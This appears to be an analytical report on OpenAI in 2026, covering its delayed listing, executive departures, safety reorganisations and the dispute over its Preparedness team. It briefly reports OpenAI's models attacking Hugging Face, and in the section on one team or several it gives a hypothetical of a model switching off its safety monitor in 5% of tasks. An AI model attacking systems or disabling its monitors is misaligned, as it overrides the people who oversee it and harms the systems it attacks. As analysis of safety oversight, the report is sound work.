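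In September OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. When demand fell short, it cut the target to as much as $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and gave investors more time. It had secured about $11 billion. One financial adviser told the newspaper that no wealthy client had shown interest, and described "lots of arm twisting" of existing shareholders. Two investors thought OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment about AI improved. That makes the round harder to fill, since anyone buying now could face a loss when trading begins.

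The reduced target is still 47% above the $852 billion valuation at which OpenAI raised money in March. It looks like a failure mainly because the company had sought a higher valuation, and because it had raised money so easily in the spring, when Friar said investors had applied for more shares than were available.

OpenAI responded to the Financial Times that its annualised revenue had risen by more than 70% in the third quarter, its annualised business revenue had doubled, and nearly 100 million people were paying customers. But the third quarter ended in September, and Forlini's report of stalled growth covers the following two months. OpenAI has also told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027, up from $35 billion in 2026. To reach that, its annualised revenue would have to average more than twice its current level of about $50 billion during 2027.

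The Financial Times' account also helps explain why reports of OpenAI's third-quarter loss differ. The larger figure, about $13.5 billion, includes the cost of shares given to employees, which probably accounts for most or all of the difference from the adjusted loss.

OpenAI can afford to delay its listing because its reported cash would last almost three years at the 2026 rate of spending, though its computing commitments will push spending up. But Amazon may hold back $35 billion until OpenAI lists, which is more than OpenAI is trying to raise in the whole of this round.

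### Anthropic lists first

Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised more than $100 billion, at least five times what OpenAI was seeking from private investors. Its share price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, below early expectations of $2 trillion. The Financial Times reported that the shortfall made it harder for OpenAI to defend a similar valuation.

| | Anthropic's listing | OpenAI's private round |
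|---|---|---|
| Valuation first expected or sought | $2 trillion | At least $1.4 trillion |
| Latest valuation | $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion (target) |
| Money raised | Over $100 billion | About $11 billion so far |
| Third-quarter revenue | $16.96 billion | $10 billion |
| Third-quarter operating loss | $567 million | About $13.5 billion |

Judged on sales alone, OpenAI's price is not obviously too high. At $1.25 trillion, the company would be worth 25 times its annualised revenue of $50 billion, compared with about 22 times for Anthropic, based on third-quarter sales. If OpenAI counted partner sales as Anthropic does, its annualised revenue would be about $70 billion and the multiple would fall to 18. Investors have better reason to worry about OpenAI's losses, which were more than twenty times Anthropic's in the same quarter (last row of the table).

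Anthropic's shares seem to have found enough buyers to hold their price once trading began. On 20 November the company sold all 147 million extra shares set aside for its banks, according to an item linked from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Banks in a listing usually sell more shares than the company first offers. If the price falls, they can buy the extra shares back on the market, which supports the price. If the price holds, they buy those shares from the company instead.

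OpenAI therefore lost the race to go public that its executives had worried about in January, but it is hard to say how much that will matter. The Financial Times' commentators suspected that OpenAI didn't want to become "the Lyft to an Uber", though Lyft in fact went public six weeks before Uber. They thought it too soon to say OpenAI had missed its chance to lead the industry. Going second also has an advantage, because OpenAI can now see how the market values a similar company and what Anthropic had to disclose. OpenAI's executives have kept to the new timetable. *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Brockman told a Wall Street Journal conference in early November that the company expected to be ready in 2027.

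### Departures among the commercial leaders

While the listing was being delayed, OpenAI lost several of the people who ran its business. The changes began on 3 April, when Fidji Simo told staff she was taking several weeks of medical leave, a day after she announced the purchase of TBPN. She has postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, a chronic illness, and had put off tests and treatment to keep working. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, moved to special projects, including the planned private equity venture. Kate Rouch, the chief marketing officer, stepped down to recover from cancer. Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, took on most of Lightcap's duties, according to Axios.

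In July Simo gave up her full-time job and became an adviser. During three months of leave, she had learned that her recovery would take much longer than she had expected, according to eNCA's *OpenAI number two Simo steps down to focus on health* (2026). The finance and revenue chiefs had both reported to her, so her departure changed who supervised the executives a listing relies on most. InternetUA's *Друга генеральна директорка OpenAI йде з компанії* (2026), citing the Journal, reports that Brockman, Friar and the strategy chief, Jason Kwon, divided her work, and that Dresser began reporting to Brockman.

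Lightcap announced his departure in the second week of August. Dresser's departure followed on 13 August, after about nine months in the job. The next day, Friar told shareholders that business revenue, which Dresser had been responsible for, had overtaken consumer revenue.

Accounts of Dresser's exit conflict. She wrote on LinkedIn that she had made "the difficult decision to leave", and OpenAI (2026) thanked her for laying the company's commercial foundation. Garfinkle's *OpenAI's new revenue chief has a simple mission* (2026) cites a colleague's sources, who suggested that OpenAI had let her go. A source told Axios that people viewed the recent departures as a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. That view is hard to reconcile with annualised business revenue, which had just grown 32% in a month, and it doesn't fit Simo, who left because she was ill. Axios' *OpenAI replaces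 revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026) credits Dresser with helping OpenAI catch up with its competitors. A week after Dresser left, her head of sales for the Americas, Kaylin Voss, resigned after five months at the company, according to The Information's *Key OpenAI Sales Executive Kaylin Voss Resigns*.

At least one article wrongly calls Dresser the chief financial officer, a job Friar has held throughout. The mistake matters because a company's finance chief has to sign the registration document, and losing Friar would have been a much bigger setback for the listing.

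Dresser's replacement is Dali Rajic, previously president of the cybersecurity company Wiz. OpenAI praised his experience with "disciplined, metrics-led revenue organizations". A public company needs that discipline because investors punish it for missing its forecasts, which start with the sales team's estimates of which customers will sign. OpenAI had reason to change its sales chief before listing, because new shareholders might have felt misled by a change just afterwards. But Rajic would have had barely one full quarter in the job before a listing at the end of 2026. That would have been a sensible reason for the delay, though nobody at OpenAI has given it. Fortune (2026) counted his appointment as the fifth change among OpenAI's top executives in a year.

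### What the delay means for the July changes

A listing deadline explains OpenAI's March cuts fairly well. The company was then aiming to go public in the fourth quarter, and nine months was enough time to close a product and have the savings show in its accounts. A deadline is a weaker explanation for the changes in late July, when OpenAI reportedly disbanded its Preparedness team, though the company denies doing so. By then, five weeks had passed since the first reports of a 2027 listing, and OpenAI had no date to meet.

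At the end of July, OpenAI could still have listed in 2026. A company can start trading within weeks of publishing its S-1 if the regulator has already reviewed a draft, and Friar had still not ruled out a 2026 listing in August. Somebody inside OpenAI may have been working towards an early date that outsiders had stopped expecting. But most of the public evidence is against the claim that an approaching listing forced the July changes.

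Investors were still putting pressure on the company. An early backer had told the Financial Times in the spring that OpenAI was a "deeply unfocused company", according to The Week's *Is ChatGPT's AI crown slipping?* (2026). Within weeks of the July changes, OpenAI was asking investors for another $30 billion. A listing in the spring of 2027 would also be based on audited accounts for the whole of 2026, so postponing it didn't hide that summer's spending from future shareholders. This pressure lasted all year, however, so it can't explain why a change came in July rather than in May or October.

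## Changes to safety leadership from February to July 2026

Before 2026 OpenAI had already broken up two teams that worked on long-term safety. It announced the superalignment team in 2023 to find ways of controlling superintelligence, AI more capable than all humans combined, and promised it 20% of the company's compute. Fortune later reported that the team never got the compute. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its researchers into the main research division. The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how prepared it and the rest of the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI dissolved that team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left for the nonprofit sector, where he expected more freedom to publish. The team's economists went to work for OpenAI's new chief economist, but Brundage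 didn't specify where everyone else would go, according to Fortune (2024). *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained in August 2024.

### February: the mission alignment team

Some of AGI Readiness's projects went to the mission alignment team, which Joshua Achiam was then setting up to promote OpenAI's stated mission. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had broken up the team in recent weeks and moved its seven employees to other teams. Achiam was given the title "chief futurist".

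Mission alignment had more in common with AGI Readiness than with superalignment. Superalignment did technical research and was entitled, at least on paper, to a fifth of OpenAI's chips, while mission alignment had seven people and a much vaguer job. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) and Gizmodo both describe mission alignment as the successor to superalignment, which makes the February change sound bigger than it was.

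The seven employees, a tiny part of the company, kept their jobs, so OpenAI saved nothing on their salaries. *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) presents the change as part of a wider effort to spread safety and mission work across research and product teams. It is unclear how much of that work the seven still do, since people who join a product team usually end up working on the product.

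OpenAI's drive to focus doesn't explain well why it disbanded the team. The company disbanded it during the code red, but Simo said the code red covered only ChatGPT and product research, and she gave her "side quests" speech a month later.

### March: Altman hands over safety and security

On 24 March, at the meeting where he announced Sora's closure, Altman told staff that he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams. He wanted to concentrate on raising capital, on supply chains and on "building datacenters at unprecedented scale", according to The Information's *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model*. (Spud was the codename of OpenAI's next major model.)

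Mark Chen, the chief research officer, took over safety and Greg Brockman, the president, took over security, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a secondhand account of The Information's report. In July, Chen told the safety teams about their new boss, which supports the claim about his role. Safety here means testing how models behave and limiting the harm they can do, while security mostly means protecting OpenAI's models and computers from theft and hacking.

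Only the reporting lines changed. OpenAI didn't close a team, and the staff carried on with the same work under different executives.

Altman had already stepped back from safety once, when he left the board's Safety and Security Committee in September 2024 (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*). That committee is supposed to check what managers do, so there was a good argument for not having the chief executive on it. In March 2026 he gave up part of his job as a manager, but he still runs the company and can presumably overrule both Chen and Brockman.

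In *OpenAI Cleaned House and Threw Out Sora, Disney, and More*, Harvey (2026) treats the handover as one of several examples of OpenAI "pruning everything that isn't ChatGPT ahead of its IPO". This is a commentator's inference, and it fits Sora better than safety, because moving a duty from one executive to another doesn't save money or make a company's accounts look better. OpenAI also wasn't concentrating only on ChatGPT at that point.

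Safety staff kept their jobs but no longer reported directly to the chief executive, Sam Altman, who said he needed more time to raise money and build data centres. A week later, OpenAI closed its spring funding round. How much the change mattered depends on how closely Altman had been supervising the safety staff, which outsiders don't know.

### July: one executive for research and safety

On 10 July, WIRED reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, had told staff he was leaving. Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and became head in 2024, after Lilian Weng left. He worked on model alignment (getting models to behave as intended), training methods that use written rules to score a model's answers, and tests for dangerous capabilities.

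Chen wrote in a memo to staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, who had been vice-president of research and head of alignment, took the new position of vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

In July OpenAI added another executive between the head of safety and Altman. TNW's headline described this as folding safety into research "again", but if the account of the March handover is right, safety had already been under the head of research for more than three months.

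| Period in 2026 | Head of safety systems | Executives between that person and Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Until 24 March | Heidecke | None, if he reported to Altman directly |
| 24 March to July | Heidecke | Chen |
| From July | Jain, at first as interim head | Glaese and Chen |

TNW reported that OpenAI was looking for a permanent replacement for Heidecke. On 18 August, a company spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety" in a statement to TNW. Jain may have got the permanent job in the five and a half weeks between the two reports, or the spokesperson may have left out the word "interim".

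PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* cites a CNBC report, published the same day as WIRED's, that Brockman was taking over the ChatGPT product business after Simo's departure. If he still oversaw security as well, he was now responsible for both protecting OpenAI's systems and running its best-known product. That would create much the same conflict that critics see in combining safety with research.

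As far as the reports show, the safety teams got a new leader but lost no staff to layoffs. Chen explained the change in his memo by saying that "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and that the time between releases had shrunk. He told WIRED that safety staff needed "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". OpenAI did not cite cost or the listing as a reason.

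Chen's explanation is believable, but it also shows how commercial pressure affected the safety teams. OpenAI chooses how often to release models, and in 2026 it was trying to catch up with Anthropic in coding. If it had released models more slowly, it would have had less reason to reorganise its safety work this way. So competition probably explains the July merger better than the stock market listing does, especially since OpenAI was already leaning towards a later listing.

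### The departures of Achiam, Heidecke and Bakalar

Achiam resigned on about 7 July, according to Gizmodo's timeline, after roughly five months as chief futurist. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reported that a "top safety and policy" executive would leave on 24 July. This was probably Achiam. Heidecke was due to leave at the end of July. Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, also left that month.

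According to Axios, the Financial Times reported the departure of Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, in the second week of August. She had been in the job for less than a year. Axios also places Heidecke's and Achiam's exits in that week, but both had announced their departures a month earlier.

Neither Axios nor TNW reports a reason from any of the four. Heidecke might have objected to the merger because it put his job further from the top of the company. But the order of events isn't clear. WIRED reported that he left after the reorganisation, while TNW says in one place that he left before it and in another that he left after it. He could have decided to leave first, and OpenAI could have used the vacancy to rearrange the teams.

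The four departures were part of wider turnover at OpenAI. TNW cites Business Insider's count of twelve executives who had left by mid-August, several of them from sales and operations. Turnover on that scale would have reached the safety teams even if OpenAI had treated them well. But OpenAI had far fewer senior people in safety than in the rest of the business, and in about six weeks it lost its head of safety, its head of ethics, its chief futurist and a former leader of its safety teams.

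Chang and Axios mention the approaching listing only as background. The Axios source who spoke of underperforming leaders didn't say whether that included the safety staff. If anything, the listing was a reason to keep the safety staff. According to TNW, 42 state attorneys general had opened an investigation into OpenAI and sent it a subpoena shortly after it filed its confidential S-1. The head of safety's departure was unlikely to reassure investors who were worried about the investigation.

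OpenAI still supported some safety work by outside researchers. On 6 April it launched a Safety Fellowship, which invites them to do independent safety and alignment projects at the lab. This is some evidence that OpenAI was not retreating from safety work in general, though fellows have no say over whether it releases a model.

The reorganisation continued after the July memo. In mid-August, Axios cited a WIRED report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a "messy" restructuring.

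### The argument over putting safety inside research

OpenAI's case for the merger is mostly about timing. If safety staff first test a model a few weeks before its launch, they can do little except ask for a delay or add filters. If they work with the researchers throughout training, they might notice much earlier that a model is becoming good at breaking into computers, for example, and could then change the training data or start building safeguards. Checks at the end also become less useful as release cycles get shorter.

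Separate safety teams can also be easy to ignore. In its August article, TNW warned that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings without acting on them. After OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team in 2024, *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* (Holmes, 2024) reported that several safety experts said keeping the team apart from other researchers might have been a mistake, partly because separation can create an "us-versus-them dynamic".

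The critics think safety staff inside research are less independent, and so have less power to delay or block a product. Suppose Jain's team finds a problem in a model that Glaese's researchers want to release next week, and fixing it would take a month. Before July, Heidecke could have taken the dispute to Chen. Now Glaese can settle it herself, and Chen may never hear about it. Even if he does, his own job is to produce better models quickly enough to compete with Anthropic and Google.

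Glaese's background is a point in OpenAI's favour, because she was already head of alignment and had worked on making models behave well. But her commitment to safety doesn't remove the conflict between her two responsibilities, and her successor might not share that commitment. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a critical newsletter article about the merger, counts Heidecke as the fifth or sixth senior safety leader to leave in two years, but argues that the structure matters more than the number of departures.

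Leike's criticism is the best known, and it predates all these changes. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". TNW's August 2026 article, citing the Financial Times, attributes almost the same complaint to him, so the complaint shouldn't count as a new assessment of the July merger. Leike later joined Anthropic, which gives him an interest in how the two companies compare, but he made the complaint before he moved.

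The history of Leike's Superalignment team also complicates the case for keeping safety teams separate. The team had its own name, two prominent leaders and a public promise of compute. If Fortune was right that the compute never arrived, being separate did the team little good. Safety staff also need resources and a senior person who will support them when acting on a warning would hurt the business. The March handover may therefore have mattered more than the July merger, because the person with the most power to support them stepped back in March.

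Holmes raised one of the objections in 2024, noting that the new structure seemed to put more power directly under Altman, who then also sat on the board's safety committee. By 2026 critics were worried instead that Altman had handed safety to the head of research. Both complaints come from the same concern about whether anyone who isn't responsible for releasing models can stop a release.

After OpenAI dismissed them in October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They recalled that until their dismissal, staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. Because the three had an obvious grievance, their account is fairly good evidence that the July merger didn't immediately silence dissent.

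The committee's independence is limited in practice because it has no known staff of its own and has to rely largely on what OpenAI's employees tell it about a model. If managers in the research division soften a finding or leave it out, the committee may not know there is anything to stop. Some of the most important findings came from Dylan Scandinaro's Preparedness team, whose responsibilities OpenAI divided up at the end of July.

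## The Preparedness team: what was reported and what OpenAI denies

In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and worked on ways to prevent one. OpenAI said the team still existed. Nobody disputes that the team lost its leader, and much of the disagreement is about whether what remains still counts as a team.

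### The team and its heads

The team dates from late 2023. OpenAI (2023) set out its plans that October, ahead of a summit on AI safety in Britain, and published the first Preparedness Framework in December. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up the team to test models for "catastrophic risks" before release, according to The Information.

In July 2024 OpenAI moved Mądry to research on reasoning. The company called this a "bigger role", but a person who saw the announcement told The Information that it looked far less prominent than his old one. A former senior employee later told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI "who was empowered at all".

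Joaquin Quiñonero Candela succeeded him, and Tejal Patwardhan ran the team from day to day. After about eight months, in March 2025, Candela became what he called an "intern" on an OpenAI healthcare team. Outsiders learned of the move three weeks later from his LinkedIn page. Sixteen months before the Financial Times report, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, had taken over its governance.

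In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness. Fortune (2025) described Mądry as the previous head, omitting Candela. Tang's *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire* reports that the base pay was up to $555,000 a year. On 3 February 2026 Altman announced that Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, would take the job. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reports that Altman called him "by far the best candidate" and that Scandinaro wrote that there was "a lot of work to do, and not much time to do it". If he left the post at the end of July, he held it for just under six months.

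### How the Preparedness Framework works

That summer OpenAI was using the second version of the framework, released in April 2025. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harms alleged in the lawsuits over ChatGPT fall far below that level, and OpenAI deals with such harms in other ways.

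OpenAI tracks a capability closely if it could plausibly lead to severe harm and the company can measure it. The danger must also be new, meaning nobody could cause it with the tools of 2021, and its effects must be immediate or impossible to prevent once it has happened. Three areas qualify, each with two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes an existing kind of danger significantly worse, while one at Critical, the top threshold, could create a danger with no real precedent.

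| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
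| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |

OpenAI also studies five other capabilities that it doesn't yet track in this way. These include pursuing a harmful goal for a long time without human direction and undermining a model's safeguards. The 2025 version dropped persuasion, which the first version had tracked, because OpenAI decided it didn't fit the definition of severe harm.

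OpenAI first assesses a new model with automated tests. It uses a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because a determined attacker might find a way around the refusals. For each test, staff decide in advance what score would suggest the model has reached a threshold. They put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. If the tests leave doubt, the group can ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as a laboratory study.

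When a model crosses a threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, and the risk that would remain. OpenAI considers malicious users separately from a misaligned model, which might do harm without anyone asking it to. Checking customers' identities helps only with malicious users. To guard against a misaligned model, OpenAI might restrict the model's internet access or have another AI monitor what it does.

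The required safeguards depend on the area as well as the level. A High rating in any of the three areas means OpenAI must tighten security around the model. In biology and cybersecurity, it must also protect against misuse before releasing the model outside the company. In cybersecurity, it must protect against misalignment before using the model on a large scale internally. At Critical, OpenAI needs safeguards even during development, and if it hasn't specified those safeguards, it must halt further development.

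The Safety Advisory Group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, or strengthening them. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

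The 2025 document doesn't name the Preparedness team. OpenAI uses "our team" for the people who develop the tests and leaves the decisions to the advisory group and the leadership. Closing the team could therefore have changed who tested a model and how well, but not the formal procedure for deciding on its release.

Under its rules, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first establish that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

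*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, described the new framework as better organised than the first and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI generally didn't specify how confident it had to be that a safeguard worked. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also broadly liked the update, but he objected that the company had quietly dropped a promise to test versions of its models trained further in risky subjects such as bioengineering, Obsolete reported.

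In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion to its Preparedness Framework that explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The new document sets a much lower threshold for serious harm than the Preparedness Framework does, and includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

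Less than three months later, on the day it denied disbanding the team, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. This understates OpenAI's 2025 revisions to the framework, which replaced the list of tracked areas. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI used milder language, promising to "evolve" the framework and build on it.

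The revision was overdue by OpenAI's own standard. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. On 1 September 2026 it designated its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes Astra's safeguards in some detail, but it uses the 2025 threshold and mentions no new version of the framework.

### What the Financial Times reported

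According to the Financial Times, OpenAI closed the Preparedness team at the end of July and gave its responsibilities to senior staff in existing teams. Different people took charge of biological and cyber risks. Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on the implications of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI. TNW and CTech retell the newspaper's story, so they don't independently confirm it.

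TNW considered Scandinaro's new brief narrower than his old one and probably harder. AI self-improvement was not a new subject for the team's head. It is one of the three areas in the framework, and Altman mentioned the safety of systems that can improve themselves when he invited applications in December.

The timing made the report more damaging. The reported closure came weeks after OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and days before the company slowed work on its Astra model because of that model's hacking ability. TNW pointed out that this sequence doesn't prove a connection.

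Brockman defended the restructuring, saying that the company's technological advances required "more robust" safeguards and that the changes would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech. Mark Chen had made much the same argument in July for putting safety under research.

In his comments, Brockman seems to be explaining a substantial change, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later position that the team was intact. But he may have been talking about the whole safety reorganisation, including the July merger, and CTech doesn't include the question he was answering.

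CTech also relays the newspaper's report that staff described frustration and burnout, and that one source spoke of "a bubbling sense of anxiety that they're not focused enough on the ball". They were reacting to months of departures and reshuffles across OpenAI, so their comments are weak evidence about the Preparedness team in particular.

### The denial and the corrections

An OpenAI spokesperson told both Engadget and TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, the three areas it tracks under the framework. The leaders all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

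Engadget added the denial to its article early on 18 August and apologised for "the inaccurate information". It also wrote that it "understands" Scandinaro is no longer head of preparedness and that this is the only change to the team. It didn't name a source for that, though OpenAI is the most likely one. The line below the headline states as fact that the company "only made a single change to leadership".

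TNW instead put OpenAI's denial at the top of its article, left the original text unchanged, and admitted that it should have asked the company for comment before publishing. It also noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

TNW argued that the arrangement "is not in dispute", since both sides described senior people in charge of separate areas. That slightly overstates the agreement, because OpenAI didn't say that those leaders belonged to other teams, which is the part of the Financial Times report that would make "disbanded" accurate. If Engadget's information is right, the specialists stayed where they were and only the person they report to changed.

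Both accounts could still describe nearly the same thing. For example, a hypothetical team of 30 people might have three specialist groups and one head. If the head moved to another job and the group leaders started reporting to the head of safety, OpenAI could truthfully say that it had kept the team, but a member who no longer had a shared boss, budget or weekly meeting might honestly tell a reporter that the team was gone. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing how many people work on preparedness and whom they report to, but it hasn't.

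Nothing OpenAI published in the following weeks settles whether the team still existed. Its announcement of 18 August describes how "safety, security, and research teams" respond to alarms from its monitoring system, but doesn't mention the Preparedness team. *Path to Astra* refers to a "preparedness evaluation" without saying who carried it out. When OpenAI briefed reporters on its new safeguards, the executives quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) were Glaese and the chief scientist, Pachocki. None of this is strong evidence that the team had gone, because companies often announce a policy without crediting the group that worked on it.

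The Safety Advisory Group evidently survived, since the researchers dismissed in October addressed their letter to it.

### Where "staff cuts" and "streamlining" came from

Engadget wrote that OpenAI had described "the staff cuts" as part of a "streamlining process" before its listing. Both phrases suggest that the company was saving money, but the evidence for both is poor.

TNW found no sign that anyone had lost a job, and CTech mentions no layoffs from the team. Scandinaro, probably the team's most expensive member, stayed at OpenAI. Engadget may have used the phrase loosely to describe people changing teams, or confused the reorganisation with the executive departures mentioned in its next paragraph. The words "staff cuts" still appear in the article above the apology.

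The word "streamlining" can also be traced to Engadget. TNW writes in its summary that "the company calls it streamlining before an IPO", but further down credits the word to Engadget. Engadget, summarising a Financial Times report, names no one at OpenAI who used the word. CTech retells the same report at greater length and quotes Brockman on integration, but doesn't use "streamlining".

If someone at OpenAI used the word to the Financial Times, they may have meant this team, the safety changes as a whole, or all of that summer's reshuffling. No named person at OpenAI has publicly connected it with the Preparedness team, and the spokesperson's denial doesn't include it, so it shouldn't be quoted as the company's reason for the change.

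Reporters seem to have made the link to "side quests" themselves. Engadget wrote that the streamlining came "after" Altman had asked staff to cut back on side quests (though the best-known use of the phrase was Simo's), but didn't claim that one caused the other. TNW went further, suggesting that the restructuring answered "by implication" whether a safety function counts as a side quest, but this is a commentator's inference.

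Cost is an unlikely motive. Removing Scandinaro's post would have saved at most $555,000 a year in base pay, and by the third quarter OpenAI was bringing in about that much every seven or eight minutes. OpenAI may have wanted to look tidy before listing, but it would be odd to start with the team that investors who worry about rogue models would most want to see.

Pressure to release models quickly is easier to connect with this work, and it began well before the listing plans. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's practices were still "really rigorous" and suggested that such descriptions weren't fair. In the framework published that month, OpenAI cited more frequent releases as a reason to rely on quick automated tests, with occasional deeper studies. Brockman's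 integration could also be a way to keep up with faster development, but he didn't say so in the remarks CTech quotes.

| Point | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scandinaro is no longer head of preparedness | Agreed | The Financial Times; Engadget's correction |
| Senior people lead the work on separate risk areas | Agreed | The Financial Times; OpenAI's statement |
| Scandinaro now works on recursive self-improvement | Reported and not denied | The Financial Times, retold by TNW |
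| OpenAI disbanded the team | Disputed | The Financial Times reported it; OpenAI denies it |
| The area leaders now belong to other teams | Disputed | The Financial Times reported it; Engadget understands that only the head changed |
| People lost their jobs | Unlikely | Engadget wrote of "staff cuts"; TNW found no job losses |
| OpenAI called the change "streamlining" | Unknown | Engadget, with no named speaker |
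| Who made the decision | Unknown | Brockman defended it, but nobody has said who took it |
| How many people worked on preparedness before and after | Unknown | OpenAI has published no figures |

### One team or several

The case for a single team is clearest when a danger falls between two areas. Suppose a model reaches High in both biology and cybersecurity. The biology specialists rely on a monitor that catches 99% of dangerous requests, so they expect ten out of every 1,000 to get through. The cyber specialists find that the model switches off its monitoring in 5% of tasks.

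If those failures affect biology requests as often as any others, the monitor will be off for 50 of the 1,000 requests and miss all of them. It will also miss 1% of the other 950, or about ten. The total is about 60 missed requests, six times as many as the biology specialists expected. Each group has measured its own area correctly, but the company will underestimate the danger unless someone combines the two results.

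OpenAI warns in its framework that a model able to get past its technical controls could compromise the company's ability to deal with "all other risks". If a High model can undermine safeguards, staff have to show that the safeguards would still work. The Safety Advisory Group should see the reports on both areas, but a central team could notice the connection while writing them, which would leave more time to change the monitor before launch.

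The same example shows why specialists should work close to the engineers. The 5% figure is only useful if it is up to date. An engineer who gave the model access to a new tool last week may know that it can now reach the monitor's settings, while a central team could still be using last month's test. TNW noted that this is why plenty of security organisations have moved their assessors into the teams that build the systems.

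It isn't clear from OpenAI's record which arrangement works better. A former employee told Obsolete in 2025 that details of safety procedures had been "very siloed", making it hard to know what the company had promised and who was working on it. Spreading the work more widely could make that worse. But the Hugging Face attack happened while Scandinaro was still running the team. According to Constantin, Pachocki said OpenAI had not been monitoring the model involved because it had underestimated what the model could do. A central team didn't prevent that mistake, though it isn't known whether the team had any say over which research models OpenAI monitored.

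TNW also argued for a team that outsiders could hold responsible. It wrote that under the old structure a named team "owned" the decision that a model had reached a critical threshold. Formally, that decision belonged to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI didn't identify in the framework. Sandhini Agarwal led the group in 2025, but her one-year term may have ended before she left the company in July 2026. A head of preparedness was still useful informally, because the public knew who had the job and would notice if that person resigned over a release. OpenAI's statement named Jain but none of the three research leaders.

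The company has also changed its mind at least twice. In 2025 it said several teams shared the work. It then publicly recruited a highly paid head and moved him to other work within six months of his arrival. There may be a good explanation, such as a sudden need for his help with self-improving models, but OpenAI hasn't given one.

A sensible compromise would keep specialists close to the engineers and have a small central group look for dangers that span more than one area. OpenAI's description of three leaders under Jain could fit that design. Jain, who has other work as head of safety, would need people with the time to compare the three sets of findings and the power to delay a model that Glaese's researchers want to release.

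## Whether safety findings still held back products after August 2026

Between August and November, OpenAI slowed work on one major model, shelved another, and twice stopped some of its most advanced training. It did this even though it had reasons to hurry, since Anthropic was growing faster and OpenAI was asking private investors for $30 billion in September. These decisions suggest that commercial pressure did not override safety findings.

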